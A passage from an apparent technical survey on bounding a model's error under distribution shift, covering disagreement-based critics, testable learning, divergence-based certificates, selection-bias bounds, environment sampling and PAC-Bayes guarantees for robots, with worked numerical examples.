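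Thresholded confidence gave an estimate that was too low in 70% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time. Rosenfeld and Garg tried adding a safety margin, which they chose using all datasets but one and tested on the remaining one. With a target of 95% coverage, thresholded confidence then reached 94.4%, and its average distance from the true error matched the logit critic's. In the cases it missed, its estimates were still 8.8 points too low on average. The critic is therefore the better choice for a user who mainly fears a large unnoticed error.

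### Can training find the worst critic?

A computer can't easily maximize the discrepancy directly, because disagreement jumps between 0 and 1. Rosenfeld and Garg instead minimize a smooth loss. On source inputs they use cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with the model's prediction as the label. On target inputs they use

$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,s_y-\bar s}\big),$$

where $s_y$ is the critic's score for the model's predicted class $y$ and $\bar s$ is its average score for the other classes.

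Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can miss the worst-case critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. The worst-case critic disagrees with the model wherever an input is more common in the target than in the source. With $K$ classes, the critic that minimizes the loss disagrees only where the ratio of source to target probability is below $K/(2K-2)$. This threshold is 1 for two classes, which is correct, but 0.56 for ten.

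Suppose there are ten classes, and one group of inputs makes up 24% of the source and 40% of the target. A critic that disagrees with the model only on this group has a discrepancy of 0.16. The ratio of the group's source share to its target share is 0.6, so the trained critic agrees with the model everywhere and has a discrepancy of zero. The bound is therefore 16 percentage points too low if the critic class contains the critic that disagrees on this group.

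Marchant and colleagues replace the target loss with $-\ln(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the critic assigns to the model's predicted class. At the minimum, $\pi$ equals the input's source probability divided by the sum of its source and target probabilities, so it is below one half exactly where the critic should disagree with the model.

They state that the new loss always leads to the best critic in the limit, but their proof has a gap for more than two classes. It assumes that a critic's top class has a probability above one half. In the example, where $\pi=0.375$, a critic that spreads the remaining 0.625 evenly over the other nine classes gives each 0.07, so its top class is still the model's. Its loss is no higher than that of a critic that puts the whole 0.625 on one other class and so disagrees with the model. The gap is easily repaired by having the critic switch to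 its second choice whenever $\pi$ is below one half.

The new loss worked better when Marchant and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with Rosenfeld and Garg's code. It gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, and it reduced the number of failed bounds for adversarially aligned networks from 13 to 6. But with both losses, the bound failed more often than the stated rate when $\delta$ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found that the bound never failed more often than the stated rate for networks trained without adversarial alignment.

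Marchant and colleagues also let an attacker change each pixel value in target images by at most 4/255 to raise the model's error while keeping the bound low. The new loss gave the largest discrepancy of three losses in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in all cases when half the images were attacked.

A larger discrepancy still doesn't guarantee a valid bound. On a dataset with 13 broad object classes, the new loss gave a bound of 44.2% before any attack, below the true error of 46.5%. With half the images attacked, the bound was 47.0% and the true error 69.7%. These are single runs, and Marchant and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from any one pair. On CIFAR-100, OfficeHome and a set of wildlife-camera photos, the new bound was 100% for every target they list, although one true error was only 24.6%. Better optimization can therefore make the bound more reliable,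 but can also raise the bound until it is vacuous.

### A learner that may refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, take a different approach, in which the learner chooses the model and tests the target inputs itself. It receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, then either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier $w$. For a chosen class of models and a given source input distribution, it must satisfy two conditions:

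- Soundness: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples, if the learner accepts, then $R_Q(w)\le\psi(\lambda)+\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if $Q_X=P_X$, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Here $\lambda$ is the joint error for the class and $\psi$ is a fixed function, such as a multiple of $\lambda$. The target inputs are unrestricted. When $\lambda=0$, which Klivans and colleagues call the realizable case, an accepted classifier has target error at most $\epsilon$.

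Soundness limits the probability of accepting a bad classifier, but not the probability that an accepted classifier is bad. With $\delta=0.01$, a learner could accept on 1% of samples from some difficult target, and every classifier it accepted could be bad. Completeness requires acceptance only when the inputs have not shifted, so a learner may reject even when the shift is small and harmless.

One way to build such a learner is to check how much of the target distribution falls where the source data leave the label uncertain. Suppose a linear classifier in the plane has its boundary through the origin, and source data determine the boundary's direction to within 0.01 radians. Labels are then uncertain only in two thin wedges along the boundary, which contain about 0.6% of a standard normal distribution. If at most 1% of the target distribution lies in the wedges, and some classifier in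 the class fits both domains perfectly, the target error is at most 1%. If 20% lies there, the learner should reject.

Another method compares moments, the averages of products of input features. The learner rejects if any target moment up to some degree differs noticeably from the source's. Otherwise it fits a polynomial $p$ of degree $k$ to the source labels, coded as $\pm1$, and predicts the sign of $p$. To see why this works, suppose that one rule $f$ labels both domains, and that polynomials $p_-$ and $p_+$ of degree $k$ satisfy $p_-\le f\le p_+$ everywhere. The sign of $p$ is wrong only where $(p-f)^2\ge1$, so the target error is at most

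$$\mathbb{E}_Q(p-f)^2\le2\,\mathbb{E}_Q(p-p_-)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}_Q(p_+-p_-)^2.$$

Both terms on the right are averages of polynomials of degree $2k$. If the source and target moments up to that degree match closely enough, these averages are nearly the same in both domains. In the source, both are small if $p_-$ and $p_+$ are close together and $p$ fits the labels well. The learner doesn't have to find $p_-$ or $p_+$; it is enough to know that they exist for its class. This comparison of moments replaces a general divergence, and it ignores any difference between the domains that doesn't affect the averages of polynomials of this degree.

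### Which models it covers, and at what cost

Klivans and colleagues give learners for the classes below, where $d$ is the number of features. A halfspace is a linear classifier. An isotropic log-concave distribution has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and tails at least as light as those of an exponential distribution. The standard normal is one example.

| Model class | Source inputs | Joint error | Running time |
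|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Any | polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Standard normal | Zero | $d^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$ |
| All halfspaces | Standard normal, or uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Any | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Intersections of $\ell$ halfspaces | Standard normal, or uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Any | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
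| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Any | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |
| Logical formulas of size $s$ and depth $\ell$ | Uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Any | $d^{\sqrt s\,\cdot\,O(\log(s/\epsilon))^{5\ell/2}}$ |

The notation $O$ hides constant factors, and $\tilde O$ also hides logarithmic ones. Without these factors, the second row gives about 40,000 steps for 100 features and $\epsilon=0.1$, and the third gives about $10^{200}$. Some classes are impractical to learn this way. For convex sets with normal inputs, or monotone functions of yes-or-no features, any such learner needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ source or target samples once $d$ is large, which is about a trillion at $d=1{,}000$.

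The guarantee still depends on the joint error $\lambda$. For the moment method, the limit is $32\lambda+\epsilon$, which is vacuous once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3%, and $\lambda$ was at least 32% in the X-ray example. An exhaustive search would reduce the limit to $2\lambda+\epsilon$, but the known algorithms for it take exponential time.

No learner can remove the dependence on $\lambda$. If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs but every label is flipped, completeness still requires the learner to accept with high probability, and its classifier is then wrong on almost every target example. The guarantee still holds because $\lambda=1$. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a new benchmark, shift multiaccuracy.

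*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts testable learning, which accepts or rejects a target set as a whole, with PQ learning, a related model in which the classifier may abstain on individual inputs that look unlike the source. Klivans and colleagues show that any PQ learner can be turned into a testable learner.

### Extension to neural networks

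Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the method to networks that predict a number. Write $L_P$ and $L_Q$ for the square root of the mean squared error in each domain. Completeness is unchanged, and soundness now requires that an accepted model $w$ satisfy

$$L_Q(w)\le\min_f L_P(f)+\min_{f'}\big[L_P(f')+L_Q(f')\big]+\epsilon,$$

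where $f$ and $f'$ range over the class of networks. The second minimum is the joint error for this loss, with a coefficient of 1 instead of 32.

The conditions on the source are milder than before. Its inputs can be bounded, if polynomials of them don't have very heavy tails, or unbounded, if their tails are lighter than an exponential's. The target inputs can have any distribution, but the labels in both domains must be bounded or have a bounded moment of degree above 2. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some condition of this kind on the target labels is necessary.

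For bounded inputs and labels of size at most $M$, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in $d$, $M$ and $1/\epsilon$ for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. For a single ReLU, which outputs its weighted input if positive and zero otherwise, the running time is a polynomial in $d$ and $M$ multiplied by $2^{O(1/\epsilon)}$. For general Lipschitz networks of depth $t$ with $k$ units in the first hidden layer, the exponential factor becomes $2^{\tilde O(k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon)}$. With $k=16$, $t=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this factor is about $2^{2560}$, ignoring constants. The algorithm fits a polynomial by a kernel method instead of training a network by gradient descent, and tests whether features built from both samples vary in the same way in the two domains.

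### What the user has to believe

| | Critic's bound | Thresholded confidence | Testable learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Any trained classifier | Any classifier with confidence scores | The output of a special learner |
| Source inputs | Any distribution | Any distribution | A distribution that meets the theorem's conditions |
| Belief about target labels | They give the model no larger discrepancy than the critic does | The source threshold still matches the error rate | Some model in the class has low error in both domains |
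| If the belief is false | The bound may be too low | The estimate may be too low or too high | The guarantee still holds, but may be too large to be useful |

On the alternating points, the critic's bound is false. A testable learner for threshold classifiers might also accept, but its guarantee would be useless rather than false, because it includes a joint error $\lambda$ of 0.998. Neither user could detect the problem from the data. The learner's user would be misled only by assuming that $\lambda$ is small, which is an assumption about the whole class of models rather than about one critic.

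A hospital can apply the critic's bound directly to its trained deep network, and can check the bound later if it collects labels. To use testable learning, the hospital would have to replace the network with a model from one of these learners and show that its source images meet the theorem's conditions.

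## Bounds when no deployment data exist

The critic's bound and testable learning both need a sample of target inputs, which may not exist before a product's release. A developer can then assume a shift limit $\rho$, the maximum divergence between $P$ and $Q$, and calculate the highest target risk possible under that limit. Alternatively, a developer who has tried a model in several environments can treat the next environment as a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones.

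### The worst case within a shift limit

If the target distribution is within total variation distance $\rho$ of the source, a fixed model $w$ with source error $p=R_P(w)$ has target error at most $\min\{1,p+\rho\}$. The worst target distribution moves up to $\rho$ of the probability mass from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong.

For a Wasserstein limit, the worst case has a dual form:

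$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}R_Q(w)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\sup_z\big[\ell(w,z)-\gamma\,d(z,Z)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between examples, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of distance. Equality needs mild continuity conditions, but the right side is always an upper bound. If the loss is $L_Z$-Lipschitz, then with $\gamma=L_Z$ moving an example never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the right side becomes $R_P(w)+L_Z\,\rho$.

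The dual form also works for error rates, which are not Lipschitz. Suppose every source example that the model gets right lies at least 0.1 from any example it gets wrong. At $\gamma=10$, the penalty for moving such an example far enough to cause an error is at least 1, the loss from that error, so the target error is at most $p+10\rho$. An average movement of 0.01 can then add at most 10 percentage points to the error rate.

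For a KL limit, the dual form is

$$\sup_{D(Q\|P)\le\rho}R_Q(w)=\inf_{t>0}\frac{\rho+\ln\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}\,e^{t\,\ell(w,Z)}}{t}.$$

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality with $f=t\,\ell$ shows that no target within the divergence limit $\rho$ can have an expected loss above the right side. The worst target reweights source examples in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$, with $t$ chosen so that the divergence is exactly $\rho$ (unless $\rho$ is large enough to allow a target made up entirely of the worst examples). The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that this worst case covers only targets that give no probability to examples impossible under the source. Limiting $D(Q\|P)$ therefore assumes that the target contains no new kinds of cases.

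For an error rate, the worst target value is simply the largest $q$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\|R_P)\le\rho$, where $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is the KL divergence between yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities $q$ and $p$. Bisection finds this $q$ numerically. It is an upper bound because grouping examples into errors and correct answers can't increase the divergence, which gives $\mathrm{kl}(R_Q\|R_P)\le D(Q\|P)\le\rho$. A target that changes only the share of errors makes the first inequality an equality, so the bound can be reached. For other losses in $[0,1]$, the same $q$ is still an upper bound.

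With a source error of 1% and a divergence limit of 0.05 nats, this binary KL inversion bounds the deployment error at 5.5%, compared with 16.8% for the square-root bound. The table shows other limits for the same model, including limits on $D(P\|Q)$, which allow cases absent from the source.

| Shift limit (nats) | Inversion, limit on $D(Q\Vert P)$ | Inversion, limit on $D(P\Vert Q)$ | Square-root bound |
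|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 42% | 51% |

Inversion has almost no advantage for inaccurate models. At a source error of 50% and a limit of 0.05 nats on $D(Q\|P)$, inversion gives a bound of 65.7% and the square root gives 65.8%. The results are close because the square-root bound treats every error rate as if it varied as much as a rate of 50%.

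A developer has to use an upper confidence limit in place of $p$. This matters most for a model with no observed errors, because $p=0$ would give a target error of zero under any finite limit on $D(Q\|P)$. If the model makes no errors on 10,000 held-out images, $p$ is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence, and limiting $D(Q\|P)$ to 0.05 nats then gives a target error of at most 1.6%.

### Certificates for trained networks

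Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the Wasserstein dual computable for some neural networks. The difficult step is the inner maximization, which finds the worst place to move each example and is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They used smooth activations and subtracted a penalty proportional to squared distance. When the penalty's weight $\gamma$ is large enough, the objective is concave and gradient ascent finds its maximum. Their certificate is the average of these maxima over the training sample, plus $\gamma\rho$ and a term for sampling error.

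Sinha and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to at least 99% test accuracy. Their plotted certificate lay above the worst-case loss they computed on test images, but it left out the sampling term. They concede that with this term the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses. The concavity condition also held for only 98% of the training images.

The sampling term is large because it covers every network in the class at once. For one fixed network, with a penalty chosen in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality on 10,000 held-out images would give a term of only 0.012 at 95% confidence.

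Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoided the need to analyse the network at all. They limit the Hellinger distance $H$, where $H^2=\frac12\sum(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$ is half the squared Hellinger divergence used earlier. Their certificate needs only the mean and variance of a bounded loss on source data. For an error rate it simplifies to

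$$R_Q(w)\le\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt p+\arccos(1-\rho^2)\big),\qquad \rho^2\le1-\sqrt p.$$

The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors is $1-H^2$. Grouping examples into right and wrong can't widen this angle. If $p$ is the error rate and $H\le\rho$, the point $(\sqrt{1-p},\sqrt p)$ on the unit circle therefore turns by at most $\arccos(1-\rho^2)$ between source and deployment. For a source error of 1% and $\rho=0.1$, this limits the deployment error to 5.7%, while the general Hellinger bound from earlier gives 15.1%.

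The method also bounds AUC by treating each pair of one ill and one healthy patient as a single example. If the distribution of images in each class shifts by at most $H=0.1$, the Mount Sinai network's AUC of 0.802 can fall no lower than 0.62. No such limit would have held between Mount Sinai and the NIH, whose images were almost completely distinct.

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, Yelp reviews and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, with a stated confidence of 99%. They describe the ImageNet result, for EfficientNet-B7, as the first non-vacuous certificate at that scale. They plot certified error against the assumed distance, so the reader has to choose a distance to get a value.

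Their printed formula for finite samples omits the usual allowance for sampling error in the mean, so it returns the measured loss itself when $\rho$ shrinks to zero. At 99% confidence, the missing allowance for 2,000 Yelp reviews is up to 3.6 percentage points. For error rates, a user can avoid the problem by replacing $p$ with its upper confidence limit in the formula with angles.

Weber and colleagues also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on CIFAR-10 and Yelp, and the certificates held but were loose. They explain that a certificate for label shift also covers every other shift of the same size. This can make it much looser than label shift alone requires. For the change in pneumonia prevalence from 34.2% to 1.2%, a classifier with a 5% source error has a Hellinger certificate of 46%. Under pure label shift, its error could reach at most 7.5%, if all the source errors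 are on healthy patients.

The certificate was much tighter in an experiment with coloured digits, where colour predicts the label perfectly in the source but is misleading in the target. If a share $s$ of the target digits has the misleading colour, the certificate for a classifier with no source errors is exactly $s$, which is also the target error of a classifier that relies only on colour.

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, one of them from Sinha and colleagues, on synthetic data. The Wasserstein certificates loosened as the network grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. The data were normal clusters that moved slightly, which suits Hellinger distance because most of the probability still overlaps. The Hellinger certificate is useless for the earlier shift that moves every example from 0 to 0.01, because the two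 distributions don't overlap at all.

More recent work focuses on the Wasserstein distance. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines an assumed Wasserstein radius with a sensitivity constant from neural network verification software, and explicitly assumes covariate shift. The earlier example of alternating points showed that the constant has to cover changes in the labels as well as in the network's output. *Concave Certificates* (2026) looks for alternatives to Lipschitz constants, since some models are robust without a finite one. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds that robustness to perturbations of a given size at test time typically requires training against somewhat larger ones.

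### Training against the worst case

A developer can also use the limit during training, by choosing the model with the lowest worst-case risk within a Wasserstein radius $r$ of the training sample. This is called distributionally robust optimization. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound how far the resulting model falls short of the best target model. Apart from sampling error and a term that compares the best achievable source and target risks, their bound is

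$$L_Z\,\max\{W_1(P,Q)-r,\,0\}+\Lambda_r,$$

where $\Lambda_r$ is the most that the risk of the best source model can rise within radius $r$. For ordinary training, the corresponding term is $L_Z\,W_1(P,Q)$. A larger radius leaves less of the shift uncovered but increases $\Lambda_r$. Since $\Lambda_r\le L_Z\,r$, a radius up to the true distance never makes the main terms worse, but it improves them only if the best source model is less sensitive than $L_Z$ allows.

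In one example, robust training does no better than ordinary training. A model $w$ between 0 and 1 has loss $|1-wz|$, and every source example is $z=1$. Ordinary training gives $w=1$, and so does robust training with any radius $r$ below 1. If every target example is $z=3$, the loss is 2 either way. With $r=0.5$, the bound is $1.5+0.5=2$, the same as for ordinary training.

Li and colleagues compare this with robust satisficing, which accepts a higher source loss so that the loss grows more slowly with the shift. With a tolerance of 0.6, it gives $w=0.4$, whose loss is 0.6 on the source but 0.2 at $z=3$. According to their theory, distributionally robust optimization is preferable when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Satisficing can have the better bound when the direction is known and the developer underestimates the size by enough.

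### Where a shift limit could come from

Engineering tolerances give the clearest justification for a limit on the shift. If a sensor's calibration can be off by at most 0.01, each reading moves by at most 0.01, so the distribution of readings moves by at most 0.01 in Wasserstein distance. This holds whatever the readings are, but only if the sensor still measures the same population. A hospital that recalibrates its scanner and also starts admitting older patients needs a second limit for the change in patients.

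Past shifts are weaker evidence. Suppose a developer has measured the change in disease prevalence at 19 earlier sites. If the next site's change is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, the chance that it exceeds the largest so far is at most 5%. This argument requires a quantity that the developer can measure reliably. It doesn't work for the full KL divergence between the image distributions, because samples can't give an upper bound on it.

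Knowing how the source data were selected can give an upper bound on the probability ratio $Q/P$. Suppose a registry contains 10% of a population, and every kind of patient has at least a 5% chance of being included. Then no kind of patient is more than twice as common in the population as in the registry, so the target error is again at most twice the source error. Using only the KL limit of $\ln 2$ nats that this ratio implies would give a much looser bound, allowing a target error of 28% instead of 2% when the source error is 1%.

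If the limit is wrong, the guarantee fails without any sign in the source data. For the model with a 1% source error, assuming 0.05 nats when the true value is 0.5 gives a certificate of 5.5% when the error could be 22%. The size of the possible gap depends on the choice of divergence. If 1% of target cases come from an unforeseen type of scanner, no finite limit on $D(Q\|P)$ holds, but a total variation limit is too low by at most 0.01, so the error exceeds the certificate by at most one percentage point.

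A developer can also calculate how much shift the model can tolerate. If the highest acceptable error is 10%, the model with a 1% source error can tolerate a KL divergence of up to $\mathrm{kl}(0.10\|0.01)=0.14$ nats. The divergence from the change in pneumonia prevalence between the two hospitals alone is 0.36 nats in this direction, so a KL certificate could not guarantee an acceptable error after the move.

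### Partial knowledge of how patients were selected

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) uses partial knowledge of selection instead of an assumed limit. The source is a biased subset of the target population. Some variables that drive selection, such as income and education, are known for both the source and the target, and are denoted $V$. Others, such as disability, are recorded only in the source, and are denoted $U$. For $U$, the developer needs only the target means and variances, which a census or national registry might provide.

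For a loss that is never negative, their bound is

$$R_Q(w)\le\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q(V)}{P(V)}\cdot\frac{\max_uP(X,Y\mid u,V)}{P(X,Y\mid V)}\cdot\ell(w,Z)\right].$$

The first ratio corrects for the known variables, as importance weighting does, and the second accounts for the unknown ones. In the target, the probability of a combination of features and outcome is an average of its probabilities at each value of $U$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. We can get this maximum from the source if selection depends only on $U$ and $V$ and the source includes every kind of person in the target.

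Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of people without a disability and 20% of people with one, and nothing else affects selection. The target error is then between 5% and 20%, depending on how common disability is. The bound lies between 20% and 25%. It can exceed 20% because it takes the maximum separately for each combination of features and outcome.

Liu and colleagues choose the variables in $U$ by fitting a selection model to the target's means and variances and keeping those with a clear effect. They tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US research biobank, by simulating biased selection. The bound was valid in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best of four reweighting methods. It exceeded the true log loss by 0.06 on average, and by more than 0.17 in about 5% of tests.

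The failures can occur because the theorem assumes exact probabilities and full coverage. With small samples or strong selection, some kinds of people may be missing from the source, and the estimate can then be too low. The weights were also very unequal in the All of Us tests, where the effective size of a source sample was only about 1/26 of its actual size.

Liu and colleagues took models trained on MIMIC-IV, the records of emergency patients at one US hospital, and estimated their performance on All of Us. The estimates closely matched the true loss for hypertension and type 2 diabetes, but they couldn't be checked for hospital mortality because there were no target outcomes. The researchers' diagnostics can reveal some violations of the assumptions, but they can't establish from records of selected patients alone that selection has no other causes.

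### Treating environments as random draws

The other approach needs no shift limit. Suppose hospitals, or any other environments, are independent draws from a distribution $\nu$, and let $R_e(w)$ be the model's risk in environment $e$. If a developer tests a fixed model in $k$ environments, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\nu}R_e(w)\le\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\hat R_{e_i}(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln20}{2k}}.$$

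The margin depends on the number of environments, even when each one has many examples. Suppose a model is perfect in three quarters of hospitals and always wrong in the rest. If ten hospitals are chosen at random, there is a 5.6% chance that the model is perfect in all of them. It would then make no errors on even a million images from each, although its average error across all hospitals is 25%.

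| Environments | 95% margin for a fixed model | 95% limit if the fixed model makes no errors | Bound on the average gap for the best of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The third column uses binary KL inversion with $\ln(20)/k$ in place of the shift limit. The last column applies Xu and Raginsky's bound, treating each environment as a single example. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 classifiers by their performance in 10 hospitals can say very little about how it will perform in an eleventh. When there was no shift, 10,000 images were enough to keep the gap below 2 points.

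These figures all describe the average environment, and the risk at a particular hospital can be much higher. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore trains models to minimize a high quantile of the risk across environments. Developers can also bound a high quantile of the risk for a fixed model. If they measure its risk accurately in 29 random environments, then with 95% confidence at most 10% of all environments have a risk above the largest measured value.

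Dong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, give the information-theoretic version. Their learning term is $I(W;D_i)$, the information that the model carries about training environment $D_i$. Their shift term is $I(Z;D)$, the information that a single example carries about its environment $D$. This equals the average KL divergence from one environment to the mixture of all of them, and it splits into $I(X;D)$ for the inputs and $I(Y;D\mid X)$ for the labels. For a fixed model and an error rate, the chance that a new environment's risk differs from the average by at least $\epsilon$ is at most

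$$\frac1{2\epsilon}\sqrt{2\,I(Z;D)}.$$

If $I(Z;D)=0.005$ nats, the chance of a 20-point difference is at most 25%.

Their bound for the training environments contains a term that doesn't shrink as the number of environments grows. The term remains because they allow the training environments to depend on each other, though they require the target environments to be independent of the training ones. For example, data from ten hospitals that share one radiology service and one type of scanner may be little more informative to a developer than data from one hospital. The margins in the table assume full independence.

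Dong and colleagues also show that changes in labelling limit how well any single model can perform. If hospitals label identical images differently, a model that doesn't know which hospital an image came from must have an average KL divergence of at least $I(Y;D\mid X)$ from the true label probabilities.

All these results assume that the next environment comes from the same $\nu$ as the observed ones. Hospitals that volunteer for a study are not a random sample of all hospitals, and a guarantee based on US hospitals doesn't cover a hospital in another country. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) makes the same point about robots, arguing that whether a guarantee is meaningful depends centrally on how the data were produced.

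### Robots in new environments

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this idea to robots, for which a simulator can generate as many environments as the developer wants. A policy tells the robot how to act on its sensor readings, and its cost is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The developer fixes a distribution $\Pi_0$ over policies in advance, then chooses a new distribution $\Pi$ after seeing $k$ training environments. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average cost $\hat C$ in those environments and the expected cost $C$ in a new one satisfy

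$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat C\|C)\le\frac{D(\Pi\|\Pi_0)+\ln(2\sqrt k/\delta)}{k}.$$

Binary KL inversion turns this into an upper bound on $C$. The guarantee applies to a robot that draws its policy at random from $\Pi$.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to drive among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, using one of 50 steering policies. With 100 training environments, the bound on the collision rate was 17.8%, and the actual rate was about 8.7%. With 10,000 environments, the bound was 9.6%, and the actual rate was 8.3%. Both bounds hold with 99% confidence. For a robot arm that learned to grasp from 2,000 simulated objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%.

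Majumdar and colleagues also trained a policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is encouraging, but it is compatible with any true rate from about 68% to 99%, and the theorem doesn't cover the transfer from simulation to a real room.

*PAC-DP* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion policies, which generate a robot's movements by gradually removing noise. Its bound applies to the loss used in training, while the higher success rates it reports, including on a real robot arm, are experimental results.

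Majumdar and colleagues then allowed the distribution of random environments to shift by a limited amount. If new environments come from a distribution $\nu'$ with $D(\nu'\|\nu)\le\rho$, two inversions give the bound, one to account for the limited number of training environments and one to account for the shift. They tested this with larger obstacles than in training, using $\rho=0.0819$ nats.

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate, no shift | Bound with the shift limit | Estimated rate after the shift |
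|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

The researchers knew the divergence because they had designed both distributions of obstacle sizes. The bound is more than twice the actual rate partly because it covers every shift within the limit, including shifts that make exactly the layouts where the robot crashes more likely. Even with unlimited training environments, the bound would be about 17%, because adding environments reduces only the part that comes from sampling.

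## Using labelled target data

A developer who can label some target examples can measure much of what had to be assumed in the earlier sections. They can use the labels to test a finished model or to train a better one.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a model's loss lies between 0 and 1, and the developer tests it on $m$ labelled target examples that played no part in its training. Let $\hat R_Q(w)$ be the average loss on this test. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the first of these limits, while a known KL divergence $D$ between source and target, in either direction, gives the second:

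$$R_Q(w)\le\hat R_Q(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},\qquad R_Q(w)\le R_P(w)+\sqrt{\frac D2}.$$

The two margins are equal when $m=\ln(1/\delta)/D$. The table uses 95% confidence.

| Known divergence (nats) | Margin | Labels that give the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 30 |
| 0.88 (the change in pneumonia prevalence) | 0.66 | 3 or 4 |

Knowing that the divergence is exactly 0.1 nats is therefore as useful as having about 30 labels. In practice nobody knows it exactly, because samples can't even give an upper bound on the KL divergence.

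The comparison covers only the margins, which the developer adds to different quantities, the measured target loss for the test and the source risk for the divergence limit. If the target cases are easier than the source cases, the measured target loss is lower, which lowers the test's limit but not the divergence limit. If the target cases are harder, the measured target loss is higher, and the divergence limit may be smaller than the test's.

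For error rates, binary KL inversion tightens the test just as it tightened the shift limits. The upper limit is the largest $q$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_Q\|q)\le\ln(1/\delta)/m$, the same calculation as for an assumed limit on $D(P\|Q)$. If a model gets 3 of 300 target examples wrong, this limits its target error to 3.1%, compared with 8.1% from Hoeffding's inequality.

The one advantage of a known divergence is that it covers every model at once. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 models on the test set has to replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(1000/\delta)$, which raises the number of labels needed for a margin of 0.22 from 30 to 99.

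### Mixing source and target examples in training

Now suppose the developer trains on $n$ source examples $Z_i$ and $m$ labelled target examples $Z'_j$. Wu and colleagues study models that minimize a weighted training loss,

$$\hat R_\alpha(w)=\frac\alpha m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell(w,Z'_j)+\frac{1-\alpha}n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w,Z_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is the total weight on the target examples. The argument for source data alone works one example at a time, so it carries over directly, and the target examples have no shift term:

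$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[R_Q(W)-\hat R_\alpha(W)\big]\Big|\le\frac\alpha m\sum_{j=1}^m\sqrt{2r^2I(W;Z'_j)}+\frac{1-\alpha}n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2r^2\big(I(W;Z_i)+D(P\|Q)\big)}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ reduces the contribution of the shift. But if $m$ is small, it also gives each target example a large influence on the model, and the first sum grows.

The earlier Gaussian example shows this trade-off with 100 source values and 10 target values. Both distributions have variance 1, and their means differ by $\delta=0.5$. The model is a weighted average of the two sample means.

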